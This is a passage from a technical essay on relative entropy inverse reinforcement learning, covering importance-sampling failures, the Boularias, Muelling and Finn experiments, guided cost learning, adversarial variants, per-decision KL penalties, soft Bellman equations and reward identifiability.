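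The reference policy can be a poor sampling policy because it rarely produces the trajectories that matter most, although it makes μ(τ)/σ(τ) equal to one. Suppose ten samples from it contain six trajectories with no b, three with one and one with two. At θ = log 6 the weights are 1, 6 and 36, so the single b, b trajectory has 60 per cent of the total and the effective sample size is about 2.6. The algorithm would settle at θ ≈ 1.22 instead of log 6, because this sample contains b, b more than twice as often as expected.

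With continuous actions, the estimate can also have infinite variance. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond exponential tilting* that a poorly chosen sampling distribution can cause this. For one-dimensional normal distributions, ρ is infinite under Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula if the sampling distribution's variance is at most half the target's. A robot arm's movements should therefore not vary much less under the sampling policy than under the model being estimated.

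### Long trajectories

The ratio μ(τ)/σ(τ) is a product with one factor per step, so small differences between the policies accumulate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the number of samples needed is roughly

exp(KL(target‖sampling distribution))

provided that the logarithm of the probability ratio stays reasonably close to its average. Fewer samples than this are very likely to give a wrong answer for at least some quantities. The result holds for the self-normalised estimate too.

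Suppose the two-step example continues for more steps, with the expert still choosing b 60 per cent of the time. The fitted model's KL divergence from the first reference policy is 0.38 per step. Sampling from that policy takes only a handful of trajectories at two steps, about 46 at ten steps and about 4.3 million at 40. Sampling from a uniform policy takes very few even at 40 steps, because it chooses b 50 per cent of the time, which is close to the expert's 60. But if the expert chose b 95 per cent of the time, uniform sampling would take about 390 million trajectories of 40 steps. Uniform sampling therefore works well for experts who behave almost randomly, but such experts are seldom worth learning from.

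These figures are lower than those based on variance. When samples come from the reference policy and the expert chooses b 60 per cent of the time, ρ doubles with every step, so at 40 steps it is about a trillion. Chatterjee and Diaconis point out that sample sizes based on variance are often much larger than necessary. But in the rare-event problems that Li and colleagues study, the two criteria give the same rate of growth.

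Long paths do not always require many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis also consider paths between opposite corners of an n × n grid that move only up or right. The sampler chooses between the two directions with equal probability at each step until it reaches the far edge, while the target distribution is uniform over whole paths. The number of samples needed grows only as the square root of n, because the two distributions differ mainly near the end of the path. Similarly, an expert who departs from the sampling policy at only a few junctions is much easier to estimate than one who departs from it a little at every junction.

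### When the samples miss the expert's region

The estimated count is a weighted average of the counts in the samples, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. In the two-step example, ten trajectories from the reference policy have a 66 per cent chance of containing no b, b. If they contain none, the estimate cannot reach the expert's 1.2 and, without slack, θ grows without limit, as it does when the reference policy cannot produce b, b. With uniform sampling, the chance that ten trajectories contain no b, b is about 6 per cent.

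Over 40 steps, it is almost certain if the samples come from the reference policy. The expert chooses b 24 times on average, and the reference policy chooses b eight times. Only about one in 28 million sampled trajectories would contain 24 or more choices of b, and the highest count in a thousand samples would typically be 17.

With several features, the algorithm diverges whenever no weighted average of the sampled trajectories' feature counts is within the slack of the expert's counts on every feature at once. Finn and colleagues encountered the same failure with neural-network rewards. When they estimated the objective from small batches, it frequently became unbounded until they added the demonstrations to the samples. With the demonstrations included, the expert's average is always a possible weighted average of the samples. But the demonstrations come from an unknown policy, so their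 sampling probabilities have to be estimated.

If the sampling policy can never produce some of the reference policy's trajectories, the estimate converges to the feature count for a model without those trajectories, and more samples won't correct the error. Trajectories that only the sampling policy can produce are harmless because they get a weight of zero.

The usual checks can miss these failures. Suppose that of ten sampled trajectories, six contain no b, four contain one and none contain two. As θ grows without limit, the effective sample size approaches four, which looks acceptable even though the fit has failed. When θ is zero and the reference policy generates the samples, the effective sample size is always N, regardless of which trajectories are missing from the sample.

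Chatterjee and Diaconis study the check that estimates the variance from the samples. They prove that for any given tolerance there is a fixed number of samples by which this check will very probably pass, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest instead requiring the largest single weight's average share of the total weight to be below, say, one per cent. Their own counterexample shows that this check can fail too. The sampler picks one of many points uniformly, while the target puts about half its probability on one of them. Until the sampler picks that point, all the weights are equal and the check gives no sign of a problem. A check that uses only the samples cannot detect a region they have not reached. In inverse reinforcement learning, the demonstrations offer a further check because they show which feature counts the samples ought to include.

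### The 2011 experiments

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation problems and a motor skill. In the navigation problems, they compared it with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which used a transition model learned from uniformly sampled trajectories. They also tried a simple classifier that copies the expert's action in the nearest demonstrated states. On the racetrack and the motor skill, they compared the method with a version of maximum margin planning. Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations score higher than the alternatives by a margin, and it has to solve a reinforcement learning problem at each step.

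To score a reward in the navigation problems, they computed its optimal policy under the true dynamics and measured how well that policy did. This separates the quality of the reward from the difficulty of planning, but it doesn't detect some errors in the reward, such as every value being ten times too large.

The racetrack had 5,100 states, each a position and a velocity. The car could speed up or slow down along one axis at a time, or do nothing. These actions succeeded 90 per cent of the time at low speed and 20 per cent at high speed. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for leaving the track. The expert provided ten demonstrations of 40 steps each. Scores were averaged over 1,000 trials. Both the relative entropy method and the maximum entropy method recovered rewards close to the true one, and the resulting policies were nearly optimal. The maximum entropy method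 had considerable help because it was given the possible next states for every action and had to learn only the success probabilities. Maximum margin planning did worse because it needed so many samples. The classifier needed 100 demonstrations to become optimal.

The second problem was a 50 by 50 grid with a reward of 1 in the upper-right corner. Each remaining cell had a reward of −1 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. Moves succeeded 70 per cent of the time, and each trajectory began in a random cell. There were again ten demonstrations, each of 100 steps. The maximum entropy method failed to learn the reward in the corner, and its policies earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this mainly to the random starting cells, which made the learned transition model inaccurate. The relative entropy method found a reward similar to the true one with only ten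 uniformly sampled trajectories.

Ten random walks of 100 steps are surprisingly few. They cover at most 1,000 of the 2,500 cells, and in practice far fewer, because random walks keep returning to the same places. In most trials, probably none of the samples reached the goal. If one of the features marked the goal (the paper does not list the features for this problem), the expert's count for that feature would exceed every sample's. With little slack, its weight would keep growing until the algorithm stopped. The reward at the goal would have the right sign but an arbitrary size, and the optimal policy would still lead to the goal. The gridworld result may therefore show that the method identifies what the expert seeks, but not that it estimates the weights accurately. The same could be true of the racetrack, where a car that accelerates at random is unlikely to finish within 40 steps.

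The third task was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string up into a cup. The states and actions are continuous, and Boularias and colleagues considered the dynamics too hard to model accurately, so they left out the model-based method. They recorded 17 human movements with motion capture and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They weighted each of 29 measurements, such as the distance between the ball and the cup, towards ten different points in time, which gave 290 features.

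To test a reward, they ran a local policy search that started from the other seven movements, altered slightly so that the ball missed the cup. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the search had an average success rate of 100% over three runs, while maximum margin planning needed more samples. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* makes clear that these successes were in simulation.

The slack matters a great deal here because 100 samples give the model only 99 free proportions to match 290 averages, so an exact match is generally impossible. The task also helped the method considerably, since one of the 29 measurements was whether the ball was in the cup, which is nearly the goal itself, and the search began close to movements that work. Finn and colleagues cite the ball-in-cup measurement as an example of the detailed domain knowledge that such methods relied on. With only three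 runs, the comparison with maximum margin planning is suggestive at best.

None of the three experiments compares different reference policies, so none tests the influence of the baseline. The paper describes the sampling policy for the navigation problems as uniform but never specifies the reference policy. If the reference policy was also uniform, μ(τ)/σ(τ) was one for every trajectory, and the navigation results do not test the correction for sampling from a different policy either.

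Herman and colleagues later compared the method with a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning that handles random transitions better. They built a gridworld from satellite images, in which moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time on open ground but only 30 per cent in forest. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning was worse at predicting new demonstrations. They suggest this is probably because it does not fully account for the randomness of transitions. Its importance weights do contain the exponential factor that favours lucky transitions.

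But the comparison also favoured the rival method, because the simulated expert followed exactly the kind of policy that method assumes. Only expert demonstrations were available, so Herman and colleagues generated the samples for the relative entropy method from estimates of the dynamics and the expert's policy. The relative entropy method therefore depended on a learned model after all, and the test cannot separate the effect of errors in that model from the effect of rewarding luck.

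## Choosing which policy generates the samples

A uniform policy chooses actions at random, so its samples rarely resemble the expert's behaviour. Some researchers instead sample from records of other people attempting the same task, while others adjust the sampling policy as they learn the reward. Both approaches can also change the reference policy, sometimes unintentionally.

### Rallies from weaker players

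Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used recorded rallies because random strokes would hardly ever return the ball and nobody has an accurate model of a human opponent. They recorded five beginners and three club players with motion capture. The other seven each played three games against one of the club players: a cooperative one, a competitive one in which he returned the ball gently, and a fully competitive one. The racket surfaces prevented spin, which is hard to record.

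Only one of the seven players beat the opponent, winning 41 of 75 rallies. The rallies from that game were the expert demonstrations. The non-expert samples came from all the games of the six losing players, plus the expert's cooperative game.

Each rally is a trajectory, and each stroke is an action consisting of where the ball bounces on the opponent's side, its speed and its angles. The features include the region of the table, the distance between the ball and the opponent, the direction in which the opponent was moving, and whether the player won the rally.

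Muelling and colleagues compared the relative entropy method with two maximum-margin methods based on Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. That algorithm normally plans a new policy for each candidate reward. The first variant instead picks whichever recorded non-expert scores highest under the candidate reward. The second works stroke by stroke. For each situation the expert faced, it finds similar situations in the non-expert rallies and compares the rewards over that stroke and the next two.

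To test the rewards, they left out one losing player at a time, learned a reward from the rest, and compared the left-out player's average reward per stroke with the expert's on 20 held-out rallies. They ignored the feature for winning or losing, which had the largest weight under every method, to see whether the other features were enough to distinguish the players. The table gives the expert's lead over each player. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, since each method scales its rewards differently.

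| Left-out player | Points in the competitive game | Relative entropy | Margin over whole games | Margin over situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner 1 | 13–33 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
| Beginner 2 | 17–33 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Beginner 3 | 10–33 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| Beginner 4 | 5–33 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.86 |
| Beginner 5 | 17–33 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Club player | 20–33 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
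| Expert, cooperating | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

All three methods place the expert above all the other players. Across the six losing players, the correlation between the expert's lead and the points the player won is about −0.83 for the relative entropy method, −0.84 for the margin over whole games and −0.64 for the margin over situations. Six players are too few to rank the methods.

Beginner 2 lost heavily but scored almost as well as the expert. Muelling and colleagues suggest that this player chose good shots but executed them badly, or that the features miss something. In the last row, the expert scored much lower in the cooperative game despite having the same skills, which supports the idea that the reward measures choices more than dexterity.

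Apart from winning, the features that mattered most were hitting the ball diagonally to the opponent's backhand and placing it far to one side of the opponent's racket. Under the relative entropy reward, sideways distance contributed 0.08 to the expert's lead on average, but 0.40 on the last stroke before the point ended. The diagonal angle contributed most on the stroke before that. Muelling and colleagues infer a two-stroke tactic in which the expert drove the opponent wide to the backhand side and then played the ball away from him.

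The statistics support this account only weakly. With the relative entropy reward, five of the ten features tested differed between the expert and the other players at the 5 per cent level, but none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. The paper's conclusion also lists flat returns as a key element, although the difference between the players on that feature was far from significant (p = 0.73).

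### When the players' action probabilities are unknown

Nobody knows how likely a beginner was to play a particular shot, so σ(τ) is unknown. Muelling and colleagues chose a uniform reference distribution. Their algorithm weights each non-expert rally by exp(θ·f_τ) alone, without dividing by σ(τ), although they describe this as importance sampling.

The non-experts therefore become the reference policy, and the reward shows how the expert differs from the people in the recordings rather than from someone who hits the ball at random. The choice of reference can even change the sign of a weight. Suppose the recorded players in the two-step example choose b 70 per cent of the time and the expert chooses it 60 per cent of the time. The weight on b is 0.41 against a uniform reference policy, but −0.44 if the calculation leaves out σ.

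Comparing a player with others is arguably more useful for studying what makes that player better, but the result then depends on who took part and how many rallies each person contributed.

The opponent is another problem because the transition probabilities cancel only if the samples and the model share the same environment, which here includes the opponent. He played gently in two of the three kinds of game in the non-expert data, but the expert's demonstrations all came from a fully competitive game. Some of the weight on distance from the opponent may therefore reflect how he moved rather than what the expert chose. Using only the fully competitive games as samples would remove much of the difference in the opponent's play.

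Researchers can also estimate the missing probabilities by fitting a policy to the recordings, or train a classifier to estimate the ratio between two policies directly. *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Audiffren, Valko and colleagues, 2015) adds a large set of unlabelled trajectories, such as ordinary drivers' journeys, to a few from an expert, without assuming that the unlabelled ones are worse.

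### Guided cost learning

The best sampling distribution is the fitted model itself, because every sample then has the same importance weight. But the model depends on the reward, which is still unknown. In guided cost learning, Finn and colleagues therefore improve the reward and the sampling policy in turn:

1. Run the current sampling policy a few times and add the trajectories to the earlier samples.
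2. Update the reward, using the demonstrations and all the samples so far.
3. Improve the sampling policy under the new reward, without letting it move far from the previous one.
4. Repeat.

If the two-step example is extended to 40 steps, reaching the expert's behaviour with samples from the first reference policy takes about 4.3 million trajectories. Suppose instead that the sampling policy already matches the model at θ = 1, and the next update raises θ to 1.2. The new model's KL divergence from the sampling policy is then only about 0.2 over all 40 steps. Since exp(0.2) is about 1.2, a handful of samples is enough for this update. Keeping the sampling policy close to the model requires the robot to generate new trajectories throughout training, whereas the 2011 algorithm could collect them all at the start.

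Step 3 also rewards entropy, so the sampling policy covers many good trajectories instead of settling on the best one. Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated point mass with a known expert distribution. Without the entropy term, the method found the right average path but no variation around it. It also found the right average without importance weights, but with too much variation.

The samples come from a series of policies, so the method divides by the average of their probabilities. It estimates these probabilities for the demonstrations among the samples by fitting a normal distribution. In the point-mass test, this estimate raised the final KL divergence from the true distribution from 231 to 273 over 100 steps.

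### The comparison with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Finn and colleagues compared guided cost learning with the relative entropy method and path integral inverse reinforcement learning, both of which use fixed samples. The three simulated tasks were steering around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole 10 cm deep with a seven-joint arm. All the methods learned neural-network rewards. The older methods drew their samples either from a random controller or from one fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning generally did better on the harder tasks, and giving the older methods more samples generally didn't improve their results.

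The relative entropy method was the better of the two older methods, so Finn and colleagues also tested it on a real PR2 robot. One task was to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. The other was to pour 15 almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. They measured success at pouring by the share of almonds that landed in the cup.

| Method | Plate | Almonds |
|---|---|---|
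| Relative entropy | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, policy from training | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, new policy from the learned reward | 100% | 34% |

For the plate, the relative entropy method used 100 samples to learn the reward and guided cost learning used 90. The middle row favours guided cost learning because its policy trained on the test position while the reward was still changing. The relative entropy method learned a reward first and optimised a policy afterwards, so the bottom row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the gap between the methods remains large for the plate but is much smaller for the almonds.

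A likely explanation for the older method's failure on the robot is that a neural network can assign high rewards to states that no sample has visited, and a policy that optimises this reward goes to those states. Guided cost learning sends its sampling policy there during training, so the next update can lower the reward. Distance from the expert can't explain the failure, because the older method's samples came from a controller that roughly followed the average demonstration.

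Even so, the learned rewards were often valid only near the demonstrations. Finn and colleagues point out that one can keep the policy and discard the reward. This is sensible if the goal is just to pour the almonds into the cup, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the reward for a new task or to describe the expert's preferences.

### The missing reference policy

Guided cost learning models the expert with

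P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, or minus its cost. There is no factor for a reference policy. The KL limit in step 3 does not supply one, because it only compares each sampling policy with the previous one. After enough rounds, the sampling policy can end up anywhere. The objective has reverted to a uniform base measure over trajectories, which depends on the units and coordinates that describe them.

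Finn and colleagues also seem to have left the reference policy out of the 2011 algorithm in their comparison. They extended the algorithm with their own objective and describe the original by its uniform sampling. Their results are therefore about the sampling policy and do not test whether a reference policy helps.

The reward that Finn and colleagues use still contains a baseline, because part of the reward is a fixed penalty, w‖u‖², on the motor torques u. The exponential of minus this penalty is proportional to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(2w) for each torque. Apart from the treatment of random transitions, the penalty is therefore equivalent to a reference policy that applies small random torques. The learned part of the reward accounts for how the arm's behavior differs from that policy.

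Any reference policy can be folded into the reward by adding the logarithm of its probability. A sufficiently flexible reward can therefore fit the demonstrations equally well without a reference policy, but it then mixes the expert's preferences with the habits or physical limits the reference policy would have represented. Reusing that reward in a new setting carries over those habits and limits too. A simple reward may be unable to represent the habits, and the fit then suffers as well. Muelling and colleagues note that the reference distribution can encode prior preferences and constraints, which makes the relative entropy method well suited to transferring an expert's behaviour to a robot.

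### From sampling to adversarial training

Guided cost learning alternates between a reward that favours the demonstrations over the samples and a policy that tries to score well under that reward. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a similar structure. It trains a generator to produce convincing examples and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that the two are equivalent if the discriminator also receives the generator's probability for each example. In this case, the discriminator's estimate that a trajectory came from the expert is

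D(τ) = P(τ) / (P(τ) + σ(τ))

where σ(τ) here is the probability of the whole trajectory under the sampling policy. Rearranging gives

R(τ) = log(D(τ) / (1 − D(τ))) + log σ(τ) + log Z

When the sampling policy matches the expert, the discriminator D is one half everywhere. An ordinary discriminator would then contain no information about the reward, but here the reward is still log σ(τ) plus a constant. If the model had kept its reference policy, the reward would be log(σ(τ)/P_μ(τ)) plus a constant. Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016) and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (Fu and colleagues, 2017) are well-known methods in this family.

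### Sampling methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods still differ widely in how they choose samples. For driving, *HAD-Gen* (2025) uses a limited set of smooth trajectories that a polynomial planner generates from the human driver's starting point. The model therefore compares the human's choice only with manoeuvres the planner can generate.

Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, object to samples that stay close to the demonstration, because these may contain few informative mistakes. Their method solves the control problem under the current reward and uses the solution as the next sample. On a simulated seven-joint arm with four obstacles, an early reward produced a path straight through the obstacles, which gave the algorithm a mistake to penalise. The method needed 14 samples, compared with 20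 and 55 for two methods that started with samples near the demonstration. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the method to human arm movements, with reward weights that change during the movement.

This approach requires a model of the dynamics, which the 2011 method was designed to avoid. The solver also returns a single trajectory with no sampling probability, so the method weights samples by their rewards alone. In the arm experiment, the method kept only the latest sample, so each update compared the demonstration with that sample alone.

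Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) also drop the importance weights in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the guided cost learning objective with an upper bound that depends only on the difference between the average costs of the demonstrations and the samples. This lets them update the reward and the sampling policy after every demonstration. Minimising the bound does not necessarily minimise the original objective. But when the sampling policy is close to the current model, the correct weights are nearly equal, so leaving them out does little harm.

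In tests by Ghanem and colleagues, their method averaged 0.68 of the expert's score during training on a task where a car must climb a hill, while guided cost learning averaged 0.25. On a hopping robot, the averages were 0.80 and 0.69. These averages depend on how fast a method learns as well as how well it performs in the end. Ghanem and colleagues gave every method the same planner as its sampling policy, which may have suited their own method best.

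*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the guided cost learning scheme to language models that solve mathematics and coding problems. A trajectory is the text of a solution, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The dynamics are deterministic, so the transition probabilities cause no difficulty. The model in training generates the samples, which are weighted by exp(R(τ))/σ(τ), again without a reference policy. The expert demonstrations are solutions by a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

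Adding the learned reward to a reward for correct answers raised a four-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 38.4 to 41.6 per cent in mathematics and from 35.5 to 39.8 per cent in coding. The learned reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for correct answers. In a separate test with a three-billion-parameter model, the learned reward alone improved accuracy on one mathematics benchmark by 13.6 points.

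Training was unstable at first, so Wu and colleagues moved the model's correct solutions into the expert data and kept only its failures as samples. This made training more reliable and improved the results. However, the samples no longer represent the current policy and the expert data no longer come only from the expert, so the reward learns to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones as well as the expert's style from the model's.

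## Applying the penalty at each decision

When the dynamics are random, tilting the distribution over whole trajectories makes both good actions and lucky transitions more likely. Penalising departures from the reference policy only at the agent's decisions avoids this, because it leaves the dynamics unchanged.

### A safe action and a gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action earns 1 point. The gamble wins or loses 2 points with equal probability, so it averages 0 points. The reference policy picks each action half the time, and the weight on points is 1.

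| Outcome | Reference probability | Points | Probability × exp(points) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 1 | 1.36 | 42% |
| Gamble, win | 0.25 | 2 | 1.85 | 57% |
| Gamble, lose | 0.25 | −2 | 0.03 | 1% |

Under the tilted model, the agent gambles 58 per cent of the time and wins 98 per cent of its gambles. No policy can produce that distribution, because a policy cannot change the coin's odds. The model's average is 1.54 points, but an agent that gambled this often with the real coin would average 0.42, less than the reference policy's 0.5. The model's KL divergence from the reference is 0.363, of which 0.350 comes from changing the coin's odds and only 0.013 from changing how often the agent gambles.

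Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces the problem to the way tilting assigns a value to an uncertain outcome. Tilting uses the logarithm of the average exponentiated value, whereas ordinary planning uses the average value. For the gamble this is log(½e² + ½e⁻²), or about 1.33, which is higher than the safe action's 1. One very good outcome can outweigh several bad ones, so the resulting behaviour is risk-seeking. When outcomes vary only a little, the tilted value exceeds the average by about half their variance.

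The mistake gets worse when an observer tries to infer the reward weight from behaviour. Suppose an expert values points with a weight of one and gambles 27 per cent of the time, as the per-decision model predicts. This expert averages 0.73 points. The trajectory model can match that average with a weight of only about 0.11, mostly by improving the coin's odds. An observer using the trajectory model would therefore conclude that the expert hardly cares about points, and would expect a gamble 48 per cent of the time instead of 27, even though the feature count matches exactly.

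Random starting points cause the same problem. In the 2011 gridworld, where each trajectory began in a random cell, tilting also raised the probability of starting in a favorable cell.

### Keeping the dynamics fixed

The remedy is to consider only the trajectory distributions that some policy π could produce in the real environment. Both P_π and P_μ then contain the same factor D(τ) for the initial state and transitions, which cancels:

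KL(P_π‖P_μ) = average under π of Σₜ log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ))

This is a sum of penalties, one per decision. The agent maximises its expected total reward minus β times this sum, where β is the temperature. The earlier examples implicitly set β to one. In the gamble, the agent now compares averages of 1 and 0, so it gambles with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27 per cent.

For a uniform reference policy, this is maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart proposed in 2010. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* explains, "causal" means that an action cannot depend on later states. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the entropy of a trajectory into a part from the policy's choices and a part from the transitions. An agent that earned a bonus for both parts would get an extra log 2 for gambling because the coin flip is unpredictable. It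 would then gamble 42 per cent of the time. A KL penalty towards a reference policy doesn't create this bonus if the dynamics stay fixed.

The two versions are identical when the dynamics are deterministic, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes for the uniform case, so the results for the driver's routes and the two-step example still hold. With random dynamics, *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) notes that the solution over whole paths may not separate into the true dynamics and a policy, as happens in the gamble.

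Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2018), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, a text that dates from 2010, allow any stochastic reference policy. They start from the tilted trajectory distribution and look for the policy whose own trajectories are closest to it in KL divergence. This gives the same answer as the per-decision penalty, because

KL(P_π‖P_θ) = log Z − (expected reward under π − KL(P_π‖P_μ))

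and log Z does not depend on π. They also study what happens when each solution becomes the next reference policy. The expected cost never rises from one round to the next. In the gamble, the probability of gambling falls to 27 per cent, then 12, then 5, and the original reference policy soon has no influence.

To compute the importance weights of stored samples in the per-decision version, one must first find the policy, which takes a model of the dynamics or a round of reinforcement learning for each candidate reward. This makes it less practical than whole-trajectory tilting, where the weights follow directly from the samples' rewards.

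### The Bellman equations with a reference policy

Bellman equations express the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it. With a KL penalty and a discount factor γ, they are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = β log Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where s′ is the next state. Q is the soft action value and V the soft value, both of which count future reward minus future penalties. The optimal policy is

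π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, give the equations in this form, with a reference policy that may differ from state to state. To derive them, suppose the values of all later states are known. In state s the agent chooses π(·|s) to maximise Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) − β KL(π‖μ). Substituting the formulas for V and π* turns this into

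V(s) − β KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s))

The second term is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy in that state, and V is its value. The average over next states is outside the exponential, so actions no longer get a bonus for the chance of a lucky transition.

If the task has a last step, one sets V to zero after that step and works backwards. If the task never ends and future rewards are discounted, one starts from any guess at V and applies the equations repeatedly. Kang proves for the uniform case that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The proof relies only on the fact that V never changes by more than the largest change in Q, which also holds when μ weights the actions. At γ = 0.9, about 44 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold.

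In the gamble, V is log(½e + ½), or about 0.62, which is the agent's average of 0.73 points minus a penalty of 0.11. V approaches the average Q under the reference policy μ as the temperature β rises, and the highest Q among the actions in the support of μ as β falls. The agent gambles 48 per cent of the time at β = 10 and about once in 22,000 choices at β = 0.1.

Dynamic discrete choice models in economics give the same choice probabilities. In these models, the agent always takes the best action, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that the observer can't see. Kang shows that if these shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, no amount of data on states and actions can distinguish this agent from one who values entropy. In the economists' model, a reference policy is an extra payoff of β log μ(a|s). Therefore, a KL-regularised model's good fit is not evidence that the expert wants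 to stay close to the reference policy, because the expert may have reasons that the features leave out.

### From the policy back to the reward

The inverse problem starts from the expert policy. Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy gives Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log(π_E(a|s)/μ(a|s)), and substituting the definition of Q gives

r(s, a) = β log(π_E(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The first term is the log-ratio reward, which we can estimate by training a classifier to separate the two policies' behaviour. In the gamble example, it is 0.38 for the safe action and −0.62 for the gamble. There is no next state, so adding V = 0.62 to each gives 1 and 0, the true average payoffs. We can't use the formula to learn that the gamble pays plus or minus 2, because an agent of this kind ignores the spread. We can't recover the temperature either, because doubling β and the reward together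 leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Watson and colleagues assume that the expert never takes an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Such an action would make the log-ratio infinite. An action that only the reference policy takes is also awkward, because it would need a reward of minus infinity.

The log-ratio can also be read as a measure of evidence. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, studies the special case in which the new policy is the reference policy conditioned on some information. Suppose a town's commuters take the motorway 60 per cent of the time overall, and one in ten belongs to a group that takes it 70 per cent of the time. Seeing someone take the motorway multiplies the probability that they belong to the group by 0.7/0.6, raising it from 10 to 11.7 per cent. The logarithm of that factor is the group's log-ratio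 reward for the motorway at β = 1. Ortega finds that even in this favourable case, behaviour determines only the relative incentives within each situation, not the absolute level of reward.

### Potential shaping

To use the inversion formula one needs V, but V depends on the unknown reward. In fact any function of the state will do. Choose one, call it V, and define r by the formula. Then Q(s, a) = β log(π_E(a|s)/μ(a|s)) + V(s), and the second Bellman equation gives

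β log Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β) = V(s) + β log Σₐ π_E(a|s) = V(s)

So the chosen function is the soft value for that reward, and the optimal policy is the expert's. Belomestny and colleagues prove for the uniform case that no other rewards are compatible with the expert, and the derivation of the inversion formula shows the same for any reference policy with the same support as the expert. A count of unknowns is consistent with this. With n states and m actions, the reward has nm entries, but the policy provides only n(m − 1) independent numbers because its probabilities add up to one in each state, which leaves one number per state undetermined.

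The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward equal to the log-ratio. Each action's reward then already includes the value of what the action leads to, so the agent does not need to look ahead. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such rewards myopic. With a uniform reference policy, the log-ratio reward reduces to log π_E plus a constant. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses log π_E to represent all the compatible rewards.

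Two compatible rewards always differ by Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] for some function Ψ of the state, which is potential shaping. Imagine a city that charges drivers 3 points to enter the centre and refunds them when they leave. Without discounting, a trip that starts and ends outside the centre costs the same as before, so nobody has a reason to change route. (With discounting, the entry charge has to be 3γ, because the refund comes a step later.)

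This freedom is often harmless. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, for fixed dynamics and a fixed discount factor, every compatible reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies that start from the same state. The log-ratio reward can therefore be used unchanged to find which of two policies has the higher value under the expert's reward.

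But the deduction and the later addition cancel only under the dynamics that produced them. Suppose a right turn at some junction used to lead into the centre, and a new one-way system sends it elsewhere. A reward that depends on the state and action still subtracts 3 points for the right turn, but the driver never reaches the place where the reward adds them back. A planner using this reward would avoid the turn for no good reason. The same can happen when the discount factor changes.

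### Assumptions that fix the reward

Economists usually settle the matter with an anchor action, one whose reward they already know in every state. John Rust's model of engine replacement, a classic of this literature, sets one action's reward to zero. In the gamble, knowing that the safe action earns 1 gives V = 1 − 0.38 = 0.62, and the gamble's reward of zero follows. Over several steps, an anchor action a₀ with zero reward turns the inversion formula into

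V(s) = −β log(π_E(a₀|s)/μ(a₀|s)) + γE[V(s′)]

where s′ is the state that follows a₀. This is an ordinary evaluation problem for a policy that always takes a₀, and it has one bounded solution when γ is below one and the log-ratios are bounded.

There may be no suitable anchor, or the expert may take it so rarely that its probability is hard to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* therefore allows a weaker assumption, that the average reward in each state is known under some chosen distribution over actions. For instance, a hospital might have separate records of average outcomes under the doctors' usual decisions, which would fix the level of reward for each kind of patient. One could also require the reference policy to earn zero on average in every state, so that a positive reward means an action is better than the reference policy's average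 in that state. The gamble's rewards would then be 0.5 and −0.5.

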